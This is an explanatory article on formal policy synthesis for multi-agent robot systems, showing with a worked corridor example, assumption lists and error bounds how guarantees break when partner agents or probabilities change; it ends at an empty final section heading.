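# Why synthesised multi-agent policies fail when other agents or environments change, and how to relax their assumptions

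## What a synthesised policy promises

Formal synthesis automatically constructs a policy from a mathematical model and a specification, and proves that the policy meets the specification in that model. A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's next action based on what has happened so far (called a "strategy" in many papers and often a "controller" by engineers). A specification is a precise statement of what the agent must achieve and avoid. In 1957, the logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem for circuits, which is to construct a circuit whose outputs satisfy a given logical formula for every possible stream of inputs. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* traces the subject from Church's problem to bus arbiters, device drivers and robot controllers.

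In a multi-agent setting, the policy acts alongside other decision-makers, such as the other robots in a warehouse. The model must describe them, and the proof applies only if they behave as described. So a policy with a correct proof can still fail when somebody replaces one of the other robots with one that behaves differently.

### States, actions and three formulas

A model for synthesis consists of states and actions. A state records everything the designer chose to track, such as the robot's position, whether a door is open and what the other robot is doing. Actions lead from one state to another. In the simplest models, each action has exactly one outcome, so the policy is a fixed sequence of actions that a graph search can find. When another agent or chance also affects the outcome, a fixed sequence is no longer enough and the policy has to respond to what happens.

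Designers often write specifications in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, introduce linear temporal logic (LTL) with a robot that patrols an office floor. The building blocks are plain statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". With p for any such statement, three patterns do much of the work:

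- G p, read "always p": p is true now and in every later state. The robot always stays within range of the wifi router.
- F p, read "eventually p": p is true now or in some later state. The robot eventually reaches the charger.
- GF p, read "always eventually p": from every point onwards, p comes true at least once more. The robot keeps returning to the kitchen, for ever.

"Always eventually" is weaker than it sounds because it has no deadline. A robot that returns to the kitchen after a minute, then an hour, then a year may still satisfy the formula, and no finite stretch of behaviour can violate it.

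### Winning against every allowed behaviour

Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as a game between a system, whose policy the designer wants to synthesise, and its environment, which includes everything the policy does not control, such as other agents. In each round, the environment picks the inputs and the system picks the outputs. The system wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the specification. A specification is realisable if at least one policy wins against every behaviour available to the environment.

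Finkbeiner's example is an arbiter that shares one bus between two clients. It must never grant the bus to both at once, and it must eventually grant every request. One solution is a five-state machine that keeps track of the requests. Finkbeiner points out that another solution ignores the requests and grants the bus to each client in turn. Both are correct, because the specification doesn't forbid granting the bus to a client that hasn't requested it. A solver may return any policy that satisfies the specification, even one the designer didn't intend.

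Few useful specifications are realisable against an environment that may do anything at all. Designers therefore add environment assumptions, which are conditions on everything the policy does not control, and ask for the guarantees only under those conditions. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, developed a restricted form of such specifications, General Reactivity of rank 1 or GR(1):

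(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)

If every assumption a is always eventually true, then every guarantee g is always eventually true. The designer can also restrict individual moves by either side, for instance by assuming that the other robot cannot cross the building in one step.

Designers restrict specifications to GR(1) because synthesis from full LTL takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. Solving a GR(1) game with m assumptions, n guarantees and N states takes on the order of m × n × N² symbolic steps. In each step, the solver computes all the states from which the system can force the play into a target set with its next move, whatever the environment does. By repeating this step outwards from the states where g₁ is true, the solver finds every state from which the system can force g₁. It chains the guarantees in a cycle so that after reaching one, the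 system can always reach the next. It also counts a state as won if the system can keep some assumption false for ever from there, because the implication is then true. N can be very large, since each extra yes-or-no variable may double it. These bounds apply to synthesising a single policy against the rest. Pnueli and Rosner proved that no algorithm solves the general problem of synthesising several policies that each act on their own information, even for two independent processes.

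A synthesised policy must work against every behaviour its assumptions allow, including unrealistic ones. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) give an example in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, where a vacuum-cleaning robot must visit each room infinitely often, provided that each door is open infinitely often. The doors can satisfy this assumption and still keep the robot out by opening only while it is far away and shutting as it arrives. Krishna and colleagues consider such doors unrealistic, but the proof has to cover them, so the specification is not realisable until the designer adds assumptions. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of synthesised robot supervisors, stresses that a GR(1) policy has to meet its guarantees only when the environment satisfies the assumptions. If one door stays shut for good, a robot that sits idle in the hall therefore satisfies the formula.

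### The highest probability a policy can guarantee

Assumptions in GR(1) are all or nothing. Designers often have some idea of how likely an event is, and want a guarantee that is also stated as a probability or an average. The standard model for a single agent whose actions have random outcomes is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states with a designated start state, a set of actions, and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The specification becomes a quantity to maximise, typically the probability of reaching a goal or the expected total reward.

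Value iteration is a common way to compute it. The solver gives every goal state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, and then updates the states that are not goals over and over:

x(s) ← max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), summed over next states s′

After k rounds, x(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal from s within k steps. As k grows, the values converge to the highest probability with no limit on steps, and the policy comes from the actions that attain the maximum. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) shows how the scheme extends to games, where the solver takes the minimum in states that an opponent controls.

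Agents that act at the same time need a different model, the concurrent stochastic game. Each agent chooses an action without knowing the others' choices, and the joint action determines the probabilities of the next state. For example, suppose a robot must leave through one of two doors while an opponent picks one to block. If the robot always picks the same door, an opponent that expects this will block it every time, but choosing by coin toss gets the robot out half the time whatever the opponent does. The best policies in these games therefore generally randomise, and the solver finds the right probabilities by solving a small matrix game at each state.

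That one half is the value of a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It is the most one side can guarantee whatever the other does. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) gives a typical promise, that a drone reaches its target with probability at least 0.95 "regardless of the actions of other aircraft". This covers every policy the other aircraft might adopt, but it holds only for the actions and probabilities in the model.

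When agents' goals differ but are not directly opposed, treating every other agent as an opponent is wasteful, so solvers look for a Nash equilibrium instead. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Its guarantee to each agent depends on the others keeping to their policies.

### One corridor, two partners

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel to the far side of a building. It can enter a one-lane corridor, where it succeeds if the robot coming the other way yields, or take a detour, which succeeds with probability 0.90 whatever the other robot does. The designer estimates from past meetings that the other robot yields with probability 0.95, and uses that figure in the model, an MDP with a single decision. Value iteration solves it in one round by comparing 0.95 with 0.90. The resulting policy is to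 enter the corridor, with a promised delivery probability of 0.95.

Then somebody replaces the other robot with one that yields with probability 0.70. The delivery robot's policy, the corridor and the detour all stay the same. The policy now delivers with probability 0.70, well below the probability for the rejected detour. The gap is much wider over ten independent runs, because the probability that all ten succeed is the single-run probability raised to the tenth power.

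| | One run | All of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the corridor, as promised | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Enter the corridor, with the new partner | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Take the detour | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Ten runs without a failure are now about twelve times as likely on the detour as in the corridor. But an advantage of 0.05 was enough to put the corridor first in the model, because taking the maximum ignores how sure the designer was of either number.

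How much harm the new partner does depends on the kind of promise. If the designer had modelled the other robot as an opponent in a zero-sum game, that opponent would never have yielded, entering the corridor would have been worth 0, and synthesis would have returned the detour with a promise of 0.90. That promise still holds with the new partner, but the delivery robot gives up 0.05 on every run with the old one. With GR(1), the designer might let the robot wait at the mouth of the corridor and ask again, on the assumption that a waiting robot always eventually gets its turn. A partner that yields to each request with an independent probability of 0.70 satisfies that assumption with probability 1, just as the old one did, so parcels still always eventually arrive, though the promise never covered arriving on time.

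### A valid proof with a false premise

The original proof is still valid after the change of partner. It showed that if the other robot yields with probability 0.95 and the detour succeeds with probability 0.90, then entering delivers with probability 0.95 and no other policy does better. But its premise is now false, so the proof no longer supports the conclusion. Rerunning the solver on the same model would produce the same policy and the same 0.95, and auditing the solver would reveal no bug.

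Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put this relation into an exact form for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. They separate an abstract guarantee Ĝ, a property of a model m and the design data x, from an operational guarantee G, a property of the real system w in its environment e. An assumption A concerns all four together and links the two guarantees:

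(Ĝ holds for m, x) and (A holds for w, e, m, x) ⇒ (G holds for w, e)

In the corridor, m is the MDP, x is the record of past meetings, w is the delivery robot, and e is the building with whichever partner is in it. Synthesis establishes the first condition. The second is a fact about e, which computation on m cannot establish. When the second condition fails, the formula doesn't determine whether G holds, so the policy may still do well. For example, a partner that yielded with probability 0.99 would make the second condition false as written, but the robot would do better than promised.

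The corridor is an easy case because its assumption about the partner is a single number stated in the model. Li and colleagues, who extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, observe that researchers rarely state assumptions in a precise and testable form. Even an explicit probability may be too strong an assumption. He and Parker use intervals because they consider exactly known transition probabilities an unrealistic requirement in many real settings.

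Computer scientists have known about this gap for a long time. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning system at Thule in Greenland signalled a large missile attack on the United States because its radar was reflecting off the rising moon. Smith argues that a correctness proof would be no protection for such a system, since it relates a program to a model, and the designers at Thule had not allowed for the moon. Smith also held that no theory existed of how models relate to the world. Designers can still test the assumptions they have listed. Li and colleagues count something as an assumption only if it could turn out false, and a probability of yielding qualifies, since a few dozen meetings with the new partner would be enough to discredit an assumed value of 0.95. An omission like the moon is harder to catch because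 nobody thinks of testing for it.

Solvers have become much better, but that does not help with either problem. In March 2026, *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* by Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis gave the language model GPT-5 one attempt at each synthesis problem and found that dedicated synthesis tools matched or beat it. By May, *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of the 1,586 problems from the 2025 reactive-synthesis competition, against 1,297 for the best dedicated tool. The language model writes a circuit, or an environment policy showing that no circuit can work. A model checker, a program that examines every possible execution, then looks for a violation and returns any counterexample for repair. The checker tests each answer against the written specification, so it cannot detect a false assumption about the partner.

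## Listing the assumptions a policy rests on

The input to a synthesis tool rarely comes with a list of its assumptions. A GR(1) specification states some of them explicitly in a formula. Others follow from the transition table, the type of model, or something the designer left out. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) defines an environment assumption as a non-empty set of environment policies, the ones the agent considers possible. It treats the transition table and the formula alike. In one of its examples, a robot moving from Room 1 can only end up in Room 1 or Room 4, and this rule restricts the environment just as a formula about doors would.

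To list the assumptions, the designer finds everything in the input that makes this set smaller. For each assumption, the designer should write down where it appears in the input and at least one change in the world that would make it false.

It also helps to mark each entry as fixed-model or fixed-interaction, because the two kinds of assumption need different repairs. Under a fixed-model assumption, the environment's possible moves and their probabilities match the model. Under a fixed-interaction assumption, the agents match the model in number, in what they control, observe and communicate, and in when they move and how they choose. If only a probability has changed, the designer can update it and solve the same model again. If another agent has started to remember past meetings, the model may be unable to represent its new behaviour, in which case the designer needs a different model.

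### What can happen, and how often

The first assumptions to list are about which transitions are possible. In an MDP these are the transitions with a probability above zero, and in a game without probabilities a transition relation lists them. Any transition missing from the model is one the policy assumes won't happen. *Compositional Synthesis of Reactive Controllers for Multi-Agent Systems* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2016) synthesises policies for teams of robots that share a grid with uncontrolled robots. Each uncontrolled robot is assumed to stay on its starting row and move left or right. The proof therefore doesn't cover an uncontrolled robot that changes rows or stops, for example because its battery is flat.

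The next assumption is that the probabilities in the function P are correct. A new floor polish that makes wheels slip more often would make them wrong. It helps to know where each number came from. In *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026), a robot plans household tasks alongside a human, and its first model of the human's actions came from 10 simulated trials of each of 11 cooking and cleaning tasks, with later trials refining it. With samples this small, the estimated probability of a possible transition can be zero, which removes it from the model. Suppose an action occurs once per trial and goes wrong with probability 0.1. The probability that it goes well in all ten trials is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and in that case a model that copies the observed frequencies will treat the failure as impossible.

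Planners that work without probabilities often assume fairness, which means that if the agent keeps repeating an action in the same state, every listed outcome eventually occurs. A jammed door violates this assumption, because it stays shut however often the robot pushes.

### Who acts, on what and when

Alur and colleagues describe each agent by a tuple (type, I, O, Λ, τ, OBS, γ), which gives several more assumptions to list. The type is controlled or uncontrolled. O contains the variables that the agent sets, and I contains those that other agents set. Λ is the agent's set of actions, τ determines which actions are available in each state and where they lead, and OBS and γ define what the agent can observe.

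There is one tuple for each agent. If a contractor brings another robot into the building, that robot has no tuple and the proof doesn't cover it.

O and Λ specify what each agent controls. Alur and colleagues require that no two agents set the same variable. If the model gives a robot control of a lift, the assumption that only the robot controls it becomes false once staff can call the lift too, even though the lift works as before.

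The order of moves is easy to overlook because the type of game often fixes it. In the games of Alur and colleagues, the uncontrolled agents move first and the controlled agents respond together. The robot that had to leave through one of two doors could guarantee escape only half the time when it and its opponent chose at the same time. If it sees which door the opponent has blocked before choosing, it escapes every time. It loses this advantage if a network delay forces it to act on old information.

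Alur and colleagues omit OBS and γ when an agent sees the whole state, so leaving these fields out of the input amounts to assuming full observation. In one of their examples, a robot can see another robot only when it is in an adjacent cell. Even this limited observation depends on a clear view of the adjacent cells, which a pallet in front of the sensor would block.

The tuple has no field for communication. Alur and colleagues let the controlled agents share all their observations, which assumes that messages arrive instantly and without errors. A single wifi dead spot breaks this assumption. A later section covers lost messages.

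### What the others want and how they choose

A model defines the agents' goals through a winning condition or reward functions. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's goal is the opposite of the designer's, while searching for a Nash equilibrium requires a separate goal for each agent and assumes that the agents are rational. If an operator starts paying for fast deliveries, its robots may acquire a goal that the model doesn't include.

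The last entry, how an agent chooses its actions, is usually the hardest to write down. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of methods for predicting what other agents will do, breaks it into specific questions. Does the agent always do the same thing after the same history, or does it randomise? Does its behaviour stay fixed, or does it adapt to what it has seen? Does the modeller know which parts of the history influence its decisions? Do several agents choose independently, or do they follow a joint plan? A software update that lets a robot learn from past encounters would change its behaviour from fixed to adaptive.

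Independence assumptions deserve particular care, because they can fail while every individual probability stays correct. Suppose two aisles lead to a loading bay, and a different robot blocks each one half the time. If the robots choose independently, at least one aisle is free with probability 0.75. If a dispatcher sends both robots out together, this probability falls to 0.5, and if the dispatcher alternates them, it rises to 1, even though each robot still blocks its aisle half the time.

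### Pedestrians as Markov chains

The simplest way to include other agents is to turn each one into a fixed random process. A Markov chain has states and transition probabilities but no actions, and its next state depends only on its current one. Wongpiromsarn, Ulusoy and colleagues (2012), in *Incremental Temporal Logic Synthesis of Control Policies for Robots*, an early example of the approach, modelled a vehicle that has to get past a pedestrian crossing without hitting anyone. They divided the road into five cells and gave each of five pedestrians a three-state Markov chain. To combine two pedestrians, the method multiplies their probabilities:

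P(⟨s₁, s₂⟩, ⟨s₁′, s₂′⟩) = P₁(s₁, s₁′) · P₂(s₂, s₂′)

Combining all the pedestrians with the vehicle gives a single MDP, which value iteration can solve. This product rests on the assumptions that the pedestrians move independently and that everyone moves at each time step. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also assume that the vehicle knows every pedestrian's exact position. P₁ and P₂ don't include the vehicle's position or actions, so the modelled pedestrians can't speed up, wait or step back in response to the vehicle.

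The number of states grows exponentially with the number of pedestrians, so Wongpiromsarn and colleagues added the pedestrians' chains to the model one at a time. Their first policy treated all five pedestrians as standing still. They then computed each policy's probability of success if all five moved according to their chains. It was 0.08 for the first policy and rose to 0.46, 0.57, 0.63, 0.67 and finally 0.8, the best possible in the full model. The policy with four moving pedestrians was ready within 12 seconds, whereas the last one took 160. All these probabilities assume that the pedestrians pay no attention to the vehicle.

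### A human model learned from data

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, started from recorded behaviour. Earlier experiments had people walk along a virtual path, avoid obstacles and collect litter. From these, researchers had learned tables that score turning left, going straight and turning right according to the distance and angle to the nearest object of each type. Junges and colleagues added up the weighted scores q for each movement and converted them into probabilities with the softmax function, where T is a "temperature" that the modeller sets:

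probability of movement i = exp(qᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ / T)

The modelled human nearly always makes the highest-scoring movement when the temperature is low, and chooses almost uniformly at random when it is high.

Sometimes two obstacles are equally near and the data don't determine which one the human reacts to, so Junges and colleagues left such cases open. Adding a robot produced a stochastic game in which the robot is one player, an opponent settles the open cases, and chance determines the human's movement. A policy that wins this game is safe however the open cases turn out. The robot and the human take turns, and the human either ignores the robot or, in a second version, avoids it like a static obstacle.

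They computed a trade-off between speed and safety on an 8×8 grid, using a fixed rule to settle the open cases, which reduced the game to an MDP. One policy had a 92% chance of crossing without a crash within 10 steps and a 93% chance within 30. Another had a 90% chance within 10 steps and a 99% chance within 30. The full game required far more computation. With the same number of objects, it had 16 million states on the 8×8 grid and 74 million on an 11×11 grid, where finding a good policy took 70 hours.

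Junges and colleagues also analysed the human model on its own and found reasons to doubt it. On a 20×20 grid, the modelled human usually needed more than 30 steps to reach the other side, because the learned scores reward reaching waypoints but don't penalise walking in circles. In many cases it had a substantial chance of walking off the grid, because the tables don't account for the edges. They thought it quite likely that some of the model's behaviour contradicts what people had done in the experiments. This is a good reason to check a model of another agent before synthesising a policy against it.

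### When a partner starts to react

Suppose the other robot has always driven by a timetable and now starts to respond to the delivery robot. Its observed frequencies may change, which looks like a fixed-model failure. But the cause is that its behaviour now depends on something it used to ignore. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, write the difference as two equations for a pedestrian near a car:

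- without reaction: yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ, νₜ)
- with reaction: yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ, xₜ, uₜ, νₜ)

Here y is the pedestrian's state, ν stands for the pedestrian's unknown intentions, x is the car's state and u is the car's control input. Only the second equation contains variables for the car.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting a guaranteed margin around a forecast. A car's planner can use it to avoid a pedestrian by predicting the pedestrian's path and measuring how far recorded paths deviated from the prediction. It then picks a radius large enough to cover, say, 95% of cases, and keeps the car at least that far from the predicted path. The guarantee requires new paths to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. But if the recorded paths allow a smaller radius, the car will drive closer or faster, and the pedestrian may react by moving differently, in which case the guarantee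 no longer applies. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes the same effect when a controller starts to take uncertainty into account and the agents around it adjust.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues enlarge the radius at each policy update by a bound on how far the pedestrian's path can shift in response. This replaces the assumption that the pedestrian ignores the car with the weaker assumption that the pedestrian's reaction is at most proportional to the change in the car's policy. Recalibrating after each update is not enough by itself. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one earlier method of this type has been proved to converge under certain conditions but has no guarantee after each update.

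Training data can also introduce an unstated assumption that other agents do not react. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) allows for people responding to a robot's actions in its theory, but its implementation trains the human model on pedestrian recordings that contain no robot actions, so the model cannot learn from them how people respond to a robot.

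A partner that follows a timetable and one that reacts to the robot can produce identical records while the robot keeps to one policy. To tell them apart, the designer has to vary the robot's policy and see whether the partner's behaviour changes. If the partner responds only to the current state and the robot's current action, an MDP can still represent it, because P(s, a, s′) includes the action. The designer only needs a separate estimate for each action. A partner that learns the robot's habits over several weeks is harder to represent, because the state would have to record the history that its response depends on.

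### Assumptions chosen so that synthesis succeeds

Many of the listed assumptions were made so that the problem could be solved. Alur and colleagues say they assume perfect communication partly because it keeps the problem in a class that algorithms can solve, unlike the general problem of agents that each act on their own information. Limited memory can also tempt a designer to simplify the model, for example by leaving out a robot. With one uncontrolled and three controlled robots on an 8×8 grid, their standard method ran out of memory on a task that combined avoiding collisions with reaching the bottom row in time. Solving the problem in pieces took 98 seconds, but a designer without such a decomposition would not have that option. Assumptions can also make up for a shortage of data. Junges and colleagues assume that only the nearest object of each type influences the human, a "rather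 strong assumption" that leaves fewer parameters to estimate.

Designers may also add an assumption to make an unrealisable specification realisable, which is one of the remedies that Tumova and colleagues list. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, include a similar step in their method for cars that share control with a driver. They learn a coarse model of the driver from simulations and look for a safe policy. If none exists, they refine the driver model or change which actions the automation controls. Refining the model is reasonable when the coarse version allowed behaviour that no driver shows. But if the designer stops refining as soon as the solver finds a safe policy, that result is weak evidence that the final model is right.

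Aminof and colleagues accept a formula as an assumption only if the environment has a policy that makes it true whatever the agent does. This rules out "the robot eventually presses the button", since the robot could make that false by never pressing it. An assumption can meet this condition and still be false in the actual building.

Tumova and colleagues explain that if the designer of a plan for an underwater vehicle assumes currents that are too strong, no plan may exist, and if the assumed currents are too weak, the vehicle may fail catastrophically. They instead have the solver compute the largest disturbance under which the task is still achievable, so that the operator can compare it with that day's conditions before the vehicle enters the water.

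Tumova and colleagues count perfect models of the robot and its environment among the assumptions that do not hold in practice. They call handling change without losing the guarantee a central open challenge. The environment may change, as may the robot's knowledge of it, the robot's abilities after a fault, or the task. Preparing for everything in advance can make the robot very inefficient, and once a change has happened, there may be no response that still provably satisfies the specification. A list of assumptions is therefore more useful if it records whether somebody measured each one, somebody promised it, or the solver required it.

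### The completed list for the corridor

The corridor model has one decision and two numbers, but it still fills all nine entries. Only the 0.95 has a stated source, the record of past meetings.

| Entry | What the model fixes | Where it stands | A change that makes it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: possible transitions | Each route ends in delivery or failure | Non-zero entries of P | Staff rescue parcels from blocked robots and deliver them late |
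| Model: probabilities | 0.95 for the corridor, 0.90 for the detour | Values of P | A robot that yields with probability 0.70 replaces the old one |
| Interaction: number of agents | One other robot | No state or probability for a third | Another robot follows the first into the corridor |
| Interaction: control | The delivery robot alone picks its route | The action set | A dispatcher starts to override its choice |
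| Interaction: order of moves | It commits before it learns whether the other yields | One decision, then a random outcome | The other robot stops and yields before the delivery robot chooses |
| Interaction: observation | It knows that it is at the corridor entrance | A single, fully observed state | A faulty position sensor reports the wrong junction |
| Interaction: communication | The robots exchange no messages | No messages in the states or actions | The other robot starts to signal that it will not yield |
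| Interaction: goals | The other robot has none that matter | Only delivery appears as a goal | Its operator starts to pay for speed |
| Interaction: way of choosing | It yields at random, with the same probability at every meeting | One constant in P | It learns that the delivery robot backs off when blocked |

The replacement robot in the original example violated only the assumption about probability. It still yielded at random, regardless of the delivery robot's policy, so changing the probability in the same table would have corrected the model.

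The other entries can matter as much. If the delivery robot could see, before choosing a route, whether the other robot would yield, it would take the corridor if so and the detour if not, and would deliver with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.995. The figure of 0.60 for ten successful runs is correct only if the other robot chooses independently at each meeting. If it instead yielded at every meeting on 95% of days and at none on the rest, the probability of success would be 0.95 both for a single run and for ten runs on the same day.

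## Measuring how much a guarantee changes when probabilities change

In the corridor example, the detour succeeds with probability 0.90, so entering the corridor is the best policy only if the other robot yields with probability above 0.90. The designer estimated this probability at 0.95, so entering is still the best policy if the estimate is too high by less than 0.05.

The guarantee has no such slack, because it fails as soon as the true probability drops below 0.95. In practice, the margin that matters is usually the difference between the guaranteed probability and the required one. If the building's operator needs parcels to arrive with probability at least 0.85, the policy has a margin of 0.10, although it is no longer the best available policy once the probability falls below 0.90.

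A guarantee that covers repeated runs tolerates less error in the probabilities it assumes. If the other robot yields with probability y, ten independent runs all succeed with probability y¹⁰. At y = 0.95 the slope is about 6.3, so lowering y by 0.01 lowers the probability of ten successes by about 0.06. For ten successes to be at least as likely as not, y must be at least 0.933.

### Finding the probabilities that matter

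A larger model has no formula this short, but a solver can still compute the slopes. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, do this for Markov chains, which is what an MDP becomes once the policy is fixed. The expected total cost x from each state satisfies x = r + Px, where r is the cost of one step and P the matrix of transition probabilities. Differentiating with respect to an uncertain probability v gives

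(I − P) · ∂x/∂v = (∂P/∂v) · x

The matrix I − P also appears in the equations for x, so each extra parameter requires solving one more linear system with the same matrix. Badings and colleagues can find the largest derivatives without computing the others. Their experiments include models with over a million states and thousands of parameters.

Their running example is a vehicle that carries a package across a grid with five types of terrain, each with its own probability of slipping. The expected journey takes 25.51 steps with probabilities estimated from samples and 21.62 with the true ones. The derivative is largest for terrain 4, at 22.96, followed by terrain 1, at 16.00. It is zero for terrain 3, which the route never crosses. But the estimate for terrain 4 came from 60 samples and the one for terrain 1 from only 12. Badings and colleagues therefore also computed how much one more sample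 would lower a cautious upper bound on the journey time. It would lower the bound by 2.74 steps for terrain 1 and 0.07 for terrain 4, so terrain 1 is the one to measure next. Its estimate was also the worst of the five, at 0.50 when the true probability was 0.25.

A derivative is accurate only for small changes. Multiplying each terrain's error by its derivative predicts a gap of 5.3 steps, but the real gap is 3.9. The method also assumes that no transition appears or vanishes, which is a serious restriction.

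### Small errors over many steps

Sometimes the designer can't say which probabilities are wrong, only that none of the distributions is far off. The usual measure of how far apart two distributions are is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. For an agent that either yields or doesn't, changing the probability of yielding from 0.95 to 0.70 gives a distance of 0.25.

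Suppose every true next-state distribution lies within e of the modelled one, and the policy runs unchanged for H steps. A short argument by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, limits the damage. They track the overlap of two distributions, which is the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities, or 1 minus the total variation distance. The model and the real system start in the same state, so the overlap is 1. From any shared state, the two next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − e, so each step preserves at least that fraction of the overlap. After H steps at least (1 − e)ᴴ is left. The same argument works for whole histories in place of single states, so the probability of any event in those H steps changes by at most

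1 − (1 − e)ᴴ ≤ H · e

With e = 0.01 and H = 20, this is 0.18, so a guarantee of 0.95 for a 20-step task falls to 0.77.

| Largest error per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The formula also gives the accuracy a model needs. For the guarantee to fall by at most 0.05 over 20 steps, e must be at most 0.0026. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to turn samples into an error margin, requires about 280,000 observations to estimate a single yes-or-no probability that closely with 95% confidence, and few designers will have that many for every state.

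Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the same bound for the sequences of labels that a Markov chain produces, and apply it to temporal-logic formulas with a deadline. They also show that the bound can't be improved without further information about the model. Their example compares a chain that never leaves its first state with one that leaves it with probability e at each step.

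Most models are not built like that, and the bound can be very pessimistic for them. For ten runs through the corridor with an error of 0.25 each, the bound on the drop is 0.94, but the actual drop is 0.57, from 0.60 to 0.03.

Many planners maximise a discounted total reward instead of a probability. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, so errors far in the future count for less. The standard error bound for such planners, the simulation lemma, counts the full error again at every step, even for the share of runs in which the model and the real system have already diverged. Lobel and Parr remove this double counting. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, their bound limits the error to 50% of the largest possible value, compared with 99% under the simulation lemma. They also state that the best policy in the model falls short of the best policy in the real system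 by at most twice the error bound. In the corridor, that limit is 0.50 and the actual shortfall is 0.20.

Bounds based on differences in probability are not much use when the promised failure probability is tiny. If a policy fails in one run out of 1,000, adding an allowance of 0.18 raises the bound to 0.181. *SPoRt* (2025) uses ratios instead. The probability of a history is a product with one factor per step, so if no true factor exceeds α times the modelled one, the failure probability over H steps grows by a factor of at most αᴴ. With α = 1.01 and 20 steps, a failure probability of 0.001 rises to at most 0.00122. No finite α works if a transition with a modelled probability of zero can actually occur.

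### Translating a change of partner

These bounds are about transition probabilities, but what changes is often the partner's policy. In a concurrent game the next state depends on the agent's action a and the partner's action b. A designer who assumes that the partner follows a policy π averages its actions out:

P_π(s, a, s′) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s, a, b, s′)

This is how the other robot's behaviour became the 0.95 in the corridor model. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the partner's policy changes by at most d in every state, so do the averaged transitions. This holds because the old and new policies agree on at least 1 − d of their probability, and the next-state distribution is the same whenever the partner takes the same action. So d can replace e in the bound for H steps. The bound still holds if the partner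 learns during the run, provided that its action probabilities stay within d of the modelled ones after every history.

The bound allows any change in the guarantee when d is 1, which is often the case. Since d is the largest change in any state, it reaches 1 even if a partner that always yielded now never yields at just one junction. For a local change like this, a tighter bound is the probability of reaching the junction, which the designer can compute in the original model. The old and new systems behave identically until then, so no event's probability can change by more than that. If the delivery robot meets the other robot there in 3% of runs, the guaranteed probability falls by at most 0.03.

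Radanovic and colleagues measure how much an agent's actions matter by its influence, the largest ratio between a change in the transitions and the change in the agent's policy that caused it. Influence lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying d by the partner's influence gives a tighter bound. Suppose the partner only decides whether to polish the floor, and polishing raises the chance of a wheel slipping from 0.02 to 0.05. The partner's influence is then 0.03, so switching from never polishing to always polishing (d = 1) changes the transitions by only 0.03 per step.

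With several partners, d has to measure the change in their joint behaviour. If n partners choose independently and each changes by at most d, the joint distribution changes by at most 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. Without independence, the individual changes do not limit how much the joint distribution can change. When the dispatcher sends both aisle-blocking robots out together, each robot's own probabilities stay the same, but the joint distribution changes by 0.5.

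A designer may not want to model the partner's whole policy. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) gives the example of a rover on another planet and a satellite that sometimes sends it a route plan. The satellite's decisions may depend on its battery and on other rovers, but the rover only needs the probability that a plan will arrive, given which plans have arrived so far. The paper proves that the error in this prediction bounds the error in the rover's transitions, and therefore its loss of reward.

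Their bound on the loss grows with the square of the number of steps. For 20 steps with rewards of at most 1, a prediction error of 0.0125 in total variation raises the bound to 20, the largest possible total reward. Lobel and Parr's method limits the loss to 4.4 at the same error. Both bounds use the worst error over all histories, which is intractable to compute for large problems. Congeduti and colleagues instead estimated it from a neural network's errors on test data, and their estimates correlated well with the actual loss.

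### Guarantees without a deadline

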